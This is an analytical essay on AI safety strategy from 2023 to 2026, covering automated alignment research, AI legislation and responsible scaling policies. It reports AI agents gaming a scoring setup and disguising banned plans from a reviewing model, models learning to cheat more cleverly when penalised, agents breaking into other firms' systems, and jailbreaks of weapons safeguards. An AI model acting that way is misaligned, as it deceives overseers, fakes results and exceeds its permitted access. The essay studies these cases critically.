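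OpenAI's 2023 plan was to automate alignment research. The company now wants to automate AI research generally, and argues that such a system could also work on alignment. But a general AI researcher could also speed up the capabilities that alignment has to keep pace with. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194* relayed a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that holds up, automation may help alignment less than it helps other AI research.

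Nine days before OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic had come closer to the original idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Kirchner had worked on the 2023 paper at OpenAI and was now at Anthropic.

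For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. Another copy of Claude checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or on a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score from a separate program, and tried again.

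The score combined three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 30%. They threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

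For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every test with Petri, an auditing tool that holds adversarial conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour.

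### How much the comparison with people shows

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and was given up to eight hours. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

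But each researcher had one attempt, with no chance to revise after seeing the result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high. The scoring rule is also hard on first attempts, because missing a single benchmark gives a score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison and note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. The result is stronger evidence that cheap, fast search beats a good first guess than that the agents have better ideas.

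The agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from its reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but these agents made little effort to hide their cheating.

Another test closely resembled the central idea of the 2023 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the gap in ability between the two models was much smaller than the gaps the OpenAI team had worried about.

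The title of Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, is bolder than the paper, which claims success only for "well-characterized" failures. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) explains why the narrower claim is right. He separates running alignment experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure, and thinks current AI is much better suited to the experiments. In Anthropic's study, people had already built the benchmarks.

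Mistakes are also hardest to catch in conceptual work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Because much of the work has no clear test of success, both the agents and the people checking them could miss systematic errors and become confident that an unsafe system is safe.

### Before the deadline

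As of late 2026, OpenAI's forecast of AI progress looks about right, or slightly too early. AI agents now do useful alignment experiments, as the plan required, but they are not yet human-level researchers. OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028, eight months after the plan's deadline for solving superalignment with such a researcher's help. Superintelligence "this decade" is still possible, and many people in the field consider it more likely than they did in 2023.

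The team lasted ten of its planned forty-eight months, and when it ended, no model could do the research that the plan depended on. So OpenAI never tested its main idea with the people and computing power it had promised. Nobody knows whether the full 20% of computing power would have changed much by May 2024. It could have supported some of the more ambitious experiments that, according to one of Kahn's sources, the team had to drop, but it could not have produced an automated researcher, which nobody yet knew how to build. Some of the team's knowledge survived, since Anthropic's study continues the same line of work with one of the same people.

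By OpenAI's own definition of success, the problem remains unsolved. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano does not think any available fix can be relied on yet. He warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without human help.

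A solution that convinces the field by July 2027 is possible but looks unlikely. It is also unknown whether the gains from automated research will last when models go through long further training, or when failures appear only during days of independent work. Chen and colleagues tested neither. Missing the deadline would be poor evidence about whether four years was a sensible target. Judging that fairly would require knowing how much computing power OpenAI had used for alignment by then and which meaning of 20% it intended.

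## The push for AI laws and institutions after 2022

Under the superalignment plan, OpenAI controlled its own deadline and budget. By then many people in AI safety had concluded that governments would have to act too. They thought powerful AI might be only years away, that technical research might not finish in time, and that ChatGPT had made politicians willing to listen. They bet that an early push would produce laws and public institutions before the danger arrived or the politicians lost interest.

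The campaigners' timeline explains their urgency better than it explains the policies they wanted. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 could have spent decades training officials and waiting for clearer evidence, and would probably not have asked for an immediate halt. But that person might still have wanted companies to report accidents or pay for the harm they cause. Few campaigners gave probabilities for dates, so nobody can score their forecast precisely, but progress since 2022 has been fast enough to make their worry look reasonable.

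The push for AI laws and institutions then attracted money and people. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor 2025), an essay hostile to the campaign, lists six organisations that lobby or agitate for it, including the Center for AI Safety and Pause AI. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million in 2023 to RAND, a large policy research institute, for AI governance work, and about $15 million in 2024 to small AI policy groups. MIRI turned to advocacy in the same period.

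### The pause letter

The campaign's first big demand was its most ambitious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if companies refused. Companies would use the time to agree on safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

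No laboratory paused and no government stepped in, so the letter's demands were not met. Whether a pause that year would have made anyone safer depends on what companies would have done with the time.

The letter's longer list of other requests fared better. It included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By December 2026 several governments were testing models, the European Union and California required developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and six American companies had promised to hire outside auditors. The letter did not cause all of this, and much of it is weaker than what the letter described.

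In 2025 the institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter, but signing takes little effort and no government has adopted the ban.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

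The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It wanted other governments to accept that the most advanced models could do serious harm, and companies to let governments test those models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to government testing before release, but neither the declaration nor this agreement was binding.

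The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which now appears regularly. The summits continued, but their subject changed. The French hosts called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

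The institutes have lasted better. Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley meeting, to examine new models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. Four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to act as industry's main contact in government. In early 2026 *Have we already lost?* reported that most such bodies still existed and many had grown, and counted this as a reason for optimism.

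For people worried about extinction, the institutes' new names matter less than they seem to. These people cared most about testing whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that work fits the word "security" at least as well as "safety". The greater weakness is that neither institute has ever had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### An executive order and its repeal

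In the United States, campaigners got their quickest result from the president, who issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order applied mainly to the government itself, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy. It covered privacy, discrimination and jobs as well as safety. Its most important provision for AI safety required companies to give the government the results of their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold above any model known at the time.

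President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. AGORA now marks it as defunct. Trump revived the idea in June 2026 with an order that gives the government 30 days to review powerful models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Trump delayed it after investors and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected.

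Fortune (2026) reports that Trump signed the order without a ceremony, having cancelled an event with industry executives because he disliked the earlier text. Campaigners had a mandatory reporting rule for fifteen months, then nothing for about seventeen months, and now have a voluntary review.

The campaign probably deserves limited credit for the return. The order also directs the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which suggests the White House was reacting to the threat that models now posed to computer systems. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model that spring because of the same threat.

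### California, New York and the bills that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that went further than the federal order. It would have required developers of the largest models to have a written safety plan, a way to shut their models down and a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that regulating models by size could give people a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models caused harm.

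Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a successor bill also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a built-in way to shut models down, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. New York's legislature passed a strong version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

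Other states also took up bills, including Illinois (SB 315) and Utah (HB 286). A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its proposed requirements, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

| Bill | Models or companies covered | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
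|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown, outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of the most advanced models | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
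| HB 286, Utah | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties from $500 million in revenue | Published safety and child-protection plans, incident reports within 15 days | Died in the state senate |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Over 10²⁶ operations | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Under revision in the House |

The campaigners' best reply to those who call SB 1047 a defeat is that failed bills shaped later ones, and the table supports this. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations went from an order that was later repealed to a vetoed bill, and then into a law. Outside audits, which California dropped, are back in the federal bill. But the provisions that could have stopped a release disappeared, and people expecting AGI soon had wanted those most. A law that makes a company publish its plan is useful mainly if somebody has the time and power to react to it.

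These state laws also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states whose laws his administration judged onerous.

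Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws is a statute. But pressure can change state law without one. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version removes important testing requirements.

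### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring and policing but barely covered general-purpose models. Safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, had already lobbied for the act to cover those models before ChatGPT made this look like a gap. The final act of 2024 covered them, over resistance from France, Germany and Italy.

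Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the act covers more models. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

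The EU AI Act is the strongest result on the list, since it is binding law and no single election can undo it. It is also the clearest case of a result that might have happened without AI safety campaigners. European lawmakers were already writing an AI law when ChatGPT appeared, and they would almost certainly have added something about chatbots without encouragement from people worried about extinction. The campaigners can more plausibly claim credit for the duties concerning systemic risk.

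### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The document asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems;
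2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any faults.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

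The accord's wording is also narrower than it sounds. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". They will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas the 2023 letter called for systems that were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each auditor could apply a different standard.

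Still, the accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by then. Anyone can check in February whether the companies did these things, which the Bletchley declaration did not allow.

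The accord came after companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other firms' systems. Those incidents probably did more to persuade the White House than three years of advocacy. Advocates can claim a smaller share of the credit, because companies had already discussed outside audits and board oversight for years when the administration wanted an agreement to sign.

### Did the campaign feed an arms race?

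Landau-Taylor's main charge is that people who warn about AI have repeatedly sped up its development. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already accused them of championing the industry they feared.

His evidence begins with DeepMind. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, months before they helped to found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their publicity might inspire people to build the thing they feared. Both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would be greater. (He knew them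 because he had been around the same circles for years.)

This history is uncomfortable for the movement, but all of it comes from before 2022, so it is evidence about publicity aimed at entrepreneurs, while the later campaign was aimed at governments. Landau-Taylor forecasts that if campaigners persuade the US government that AI decides the future of humanity, it will take over the research rather than stop it, probably through the military, and employ the same researchers.

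That has not happened so far. Private companies still build the leading models, and the accord leaves them in charge. The government does talk about a race, and Trump said he disliked the stricter draft order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But politicians would want to compete with China without prompting from safety campaigners. A government convinced that superintelligence would settle everything would also have been unlikely to approve sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had done so by May 2026, though none of the chips had shipped by then. Landau-Taylor gave no date, so his forecast may still come true.

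He also sees no basis for the campaigners' assumption that society will handle AGI better in 2032 than in 2027, which is their reason for wanting a delay. He argues that government competence rises and falls, and has lately been falling in America, so an arbitrary delay could easily mean that AGI arrives when government is worse. Since he thinks nobody can predict when AGI will come, he favors improving institutions in general, which would help whenever it comes.

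One reader who accepted much of Landau-Taylor's history answered that a dangerous technology is likely to do visible but limited damage first, and that a slower pace leaves more time to learn from it. The events of 2026 support the reader. The administration began by abolishing safety reporting, but it brought back a version in June and then signed the accord because it had seen what the models could do. Landau-Taylor is right that nobody in 2023 could have known which administration would have to learn. His alternative is also closer to the campaign than he acknowledges. He wants officials who understand the fields they regulate, and the safety institutes have put technical experts into government for that purpose.

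In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor complains that the coalition has no agreed platform, with some members wanting legal benchmarks and others calling them a distraction. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader doubted that a single safety plan was possible or even desirable when more and more people are reacting to AI in their own ways.

### Did it tie safety to one party?

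One strategist wrote in early 2025 that many people in AI governance had assumed another Democratic administration or planned around one, and thought the movement had few allies, if any, close to the new president. A safety researcher recalled deciding on election night in 2024 that AI governance was now "on hard mode", and said a year later that this had proved true. Some members of the administration openly opposed AI safety, and a few believed it was a scheme by Anthropic to write the rules for its rivals.

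People in the movement disagreed about who was to blame. When the researcher called the administration stupid and corrupt, one reader objected that nobody can solve a national problem while half the voters think they are hated. The reader also thought Anthropic had missed a chance to win credibility on the right by publicly tackling racial bias in language models. Conservatives might then have defended the company in its dispute with the Department of War instead of assuming it deserved what it got, though there is no way to test this.

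Positions on AI laws seem to cross party lines. Nancy Pelosi, the Democrats' former leader in the House, opposed SB 1047, Elon Musk supported it, and a Democrat vetoed it. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. Utah's HB 286 came from a Republican, Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent and died after the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and was among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

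The opposition therefore came mainly from the White House, some investors and parts of the industry. This weakens the charge that campaigners made AI safety a Democratic cause, but not the criticism that they had neglected the people who would hold executive power if the Democrats lost.

### Insiders and the public

Critics on the movement's more radical side blame its approach to advocacy. They argue that most policy organisations negotiated with officials and watered down their message, even though many of their staff privately believed that AI could kill everyone. These critics think politicians and voters respond well to blunt honesty because they do not want to die either. MIRI chose to be blunt in its own advocacy.

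Others in the same discussions doubt that it is so simple. One argued that every campaign, including the blunt ones, chooses which part of the truth to tell. In this view, the blunt campaigners talk about halting AI, which is easy to explain, and avoid the stranger question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. Outsiders notice the omission and suspect something sinister. Another worried about what the public wants. *Have we already lost?* reports that Americans broadly supported measures such as SB 1047 and are deeply sceptical of AI, but for reasons like electricity use and lost jobs. Laws that address those complaints may do nothing about extinction risk, and could use up the willingness to regulate.

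The election of November 2026 fits that worry. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and many candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. Public anger has made AI a political issue, which insiders never managed to do, though the public is angry about different things from the ones insiders raised.

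The results do not show whether public pressure or work with insiders is more effective. The pause letter made a plain, public demand, and no one paused. Work with insiders produced an executive order within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the next president revoked it. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but California's has been in force only since January 2026, and passing it took both legislators who felt public pressure and experts who could draft a bill.

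### How much turned on the 2024 election

The election directly undid one of the results above, the executive order, and changed the purpose of another, the American institute. It also led to the federal attack on state laws and the loss of American support for the summits. The pause letter had clearly failed by the end of 2023, and SB 1047 was vetoed five weeks before the vote, so the election caused neither. California, New York and the European Union still passed or applied their rules afterward.

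A Democratic victory would probably have kept the reporting duty in force, but would not necessarily have produced a federal law. Congress passed none on advanced AI in 2023 or 2024, although senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had jointly proposed a licensing body. Because of the election, the movement lost about seventeen months of formal federal oversight and had a voluntary rule instead of a mandatory one. The loss was real, but much smaller than the talk of catastrophe in early 2025 suggested.

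Losing the executive order was bad luck for someone with short AI timelines, but someone with long timelines should have expected it. Polls in 2024 put the presidential race near even, so suppose an executive order has a 50% chance of surviving each presidential election. Someone who expected dangerous AI by 2027 needed Biden's order to survive only one. Someone who shared Cotra's median of 2040 needed it to survive four, a chance of about 6%, and should have treated it as temporary from the day Biden signed it. The order was still worth having, since it took little effort and Congress was offering nothing better, but it was a poor basis for anything that had to last into the 2030s.

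The lack of Republican allies is harder to excuse. Getting to know Republicans would have taken a few people and some patience, and they had about a 50% chance of winning. The movement had spent years urging others to prepare for a 10% risk, so it should have prepared for a Republican win.

The opposite mistake, alienating the Democrats for the sake of the new administration, was also possible. The strategist who wrote in early 2025 warned against it, giving the Democrats a 70% chance of retaking the House in 2026 and only a 20% chance of retaking the Senate. The Democrats won both, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

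Their majorities have already changed the FRONTIER Act. The first version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, published an outline that would allow stricter state laws and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Politico reported that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes.

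Democrats don't have the votes to do so alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than they have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than they have. Some Republicans are willing to help, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, one of the three chairs of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

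## Company promises to pause at danger thresholds

While campaigners for AI laws waited for politicians to act, a smaller group sought promises from AI companies. In 2023 METR began promoting the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. In an RSP, a company states which abilities would make its models too dangerous to handle with its current protections, and promises to stop releasing or scaling up models at that point until the protections improve. Scaling up means making models more capable, with more computing power or better algorithms. Such promises are called if-then commitments.

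### Promise now, pause later

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped run Open Philanthropy, developed the idea with METR. He thought transformative AI could come soon and that the world was not ready for it. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

A promise to pause when AI reaches a dangerous ability, rather than on a set date, suits people who disagree about timelines. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 gives up nothing by making that promise in 2023, and someone who expects it in 2027 still gets a pause in time. Karnofsky therefore expected conditional pauses to win much broader support than an immediate one, and hoped this support would make good regulation easier. *RSPs are pauses done right* made a similar case against the pause campaign, calling its demands too vague.

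*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a defense of RSPs, estimates that very good ones, well implemented, would cut the risk tenfold. That figure reflects the chance of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe. The writer was right to worry mainly about implementation. If good implementation removes 90% of the risk and bad implementation removes none, a 50% chance of good implementation leaves 55% of the original risk, and a 10% chance leaves 91%.

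METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called the policies a first step and warned that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough. METR also suggested that a company could keep scaling if its rivals rushed ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Some critics wanted to rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that no government would mistake them for adequate regulation.

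### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic adopted the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. The policy defined ASL-3 but left the definition of ASL-4 until the company got closer to it. Anthropic compared this approach to building an aeroplane while flying it.

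One ASL-3 danger was a model that could help somebody make biological weapons. The policy was supposed to work like this:

1. Anthropic tests its models every three months, and whenever the effective computation behind them (the amount used, adjusted for better algorithms) has grown fourfold.
2. It sets the alarm low, so that the tests should go off before a model truly has the dangerous ability.
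3. If they go off, Anthropic must have the ASL-3 safeguards in place before it scales further or releases the model. Otherwise it pauses.
4. The safeguards have to block dangerous uses of the model, and protect its weights so well that even a government could steal them only at significant expense.
5. Before training goes further, Anthropic must also write the tests for ASL-4.

Critics quickly pointed out that the policy was unclear about whether Anthropic's researchers should prepare first or go ahead and see if they thought there was a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase would set off the alarm. Others doubted that "pause" was the right word, because a company with Anthropic's resources could complete a list of security measures and carry on.

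The critics were right about ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 without having to pause. Anthropic also didn't follow the steps exactly. A 2024 revision had replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that a model was well short of the threshold, and by 2025 Anthropic could no longer show this for biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

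The threshold was supposed to produce clear evidence of danger, but it led to an argument about whether there was any. This matters more for the policy's wider purpose than for Anthropic's own safety, because the company could take the precaution anyway but could not persuade rivals or governments with evidence that it found inconclusive itself.

As part of the new safeguards, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block help with such weapons. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have done this as well without an RSP. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common target. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

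Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic's policy, guessed in 2026 that anybody could get past any model's protections with about ten hours' work, a minor obstacle to a serious attacker. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards at issue did not cover. The person behind that example then explained that a later attack on the biological safeguards had succeeded after roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw. That is more work than Habryka assumed, but still not much for a determined group.

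### The plan of 2024

By 2024 company promises were the first stage of a larger strategy. *Have we already lost?*, the series that reviewed the state of AI safety in early 2026, describes three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through RSPs and through "red lines" that governments would forbid companies to cross. A less popular option was to get many months ahead in the race and then spend the lead on safety.
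2. Build AI that is good at research but not too powerful, and keep it aligned or under control well enough to get useful work out of it. Makeshift methods would do, provided they worked on models that could double or triple the speed of research.
3. Turn that work into technical and political solutions before superintelligence arrives.

The third step received the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

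The plan assumed that nobody could stop AI development soon, but that politicians and companies might agree to stop later, once the danger was obvious. It also assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. Fairly weak systems would have to provide that help, and researchers would have to describe the problems precisely enough for those systems to work on them.

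These beliefs led people to Anthropic, which offered technical research, a model for voluntary promises and influence over the industry. They also led people to work on evaluations, or "evals", which are tests for dangerous abilities, because a company can't promise to stop at a threshold that nobody can measure. One reader objected that this had been the plan of a particular group, never of the whole field.

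The plan was based on the belief that AI would advance too fast for human researchers to solve alignment unaided, but slowly enough for tests, promises and political will to mature first. The first half of that belief still looks reasonable. The plan's second step, handing alignment research to AI, has at least begun, since AI agents now carry out some experiments. The first step, getting the tests, promises and political will in place, has fared much worse. The ambitious research that AI was supposed to take over has not paid off in a big way so far.

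### What other companies adopted

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which was part of what Anthropic had hoped for. It called the process a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards.

The frameworks that copied the original were weaker. Someone who had helped write METR's first post on RSPs judged in 2026 that OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks were the next best, but substantially less strict about when a company could continue. Many of the others never mentioned withdrawing a model from use. The same person thought xAI had plausibly already broken its own policy.

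Anthropic then loosened its own pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

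| If AI can | Anthropic plans, whatever others do | Anthropic recommends for every leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons | To keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams to make far deadlier weapons | To extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
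| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including in AI itself | To run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish what it finds | The same argument for attackers backed by leading states and for the company's own staff, plus evidence that the AI will not cause a catastrophe by itself |

The new policy added a public roadmap and public risk reports. The roadmap sets goals for safety work, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The risk reports, due every three to six months, must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the dangers. If that explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve it. Anthropic promised a full outside review only for reports that cover extremely capable models and leave out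 important information.

An appendix still contains a promise to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it does at least as well. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the case people in AI safety fear most.

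Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has the same main parts, including the appendix on competitors.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Karnofsky led the revision and explained it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post that gives his own views, not the company's. He denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal. He had wanted RSPs to push companies to work on safety, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

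Karnofsky's main complaint was about the later thresholds. People generally understood the old policy to require protection of model weights against state-backed hackers once AI reached certain levels, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

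The policy was meant to work without predicting dates, but what it requires depends on how soon AI reaches the danger threshold. If a safeguard takes five years to build, a company that reaches the threshold in eight years doesn't have to pause, while one that reaches it in two has to pause for three years. Anthropic wrote its pledge without deciding whether it was promising a pause that long, and AI advanced quickly enough that it had to decide.

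The second complaint was about honesty. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring enormous costs or a pause. Karnofsky thought this distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk as well as its planning. He now prefers ambitious but achievable targets, and thinks the jailbreak protections worked because they were both.

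Anthropic's third reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Karnofsky added that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

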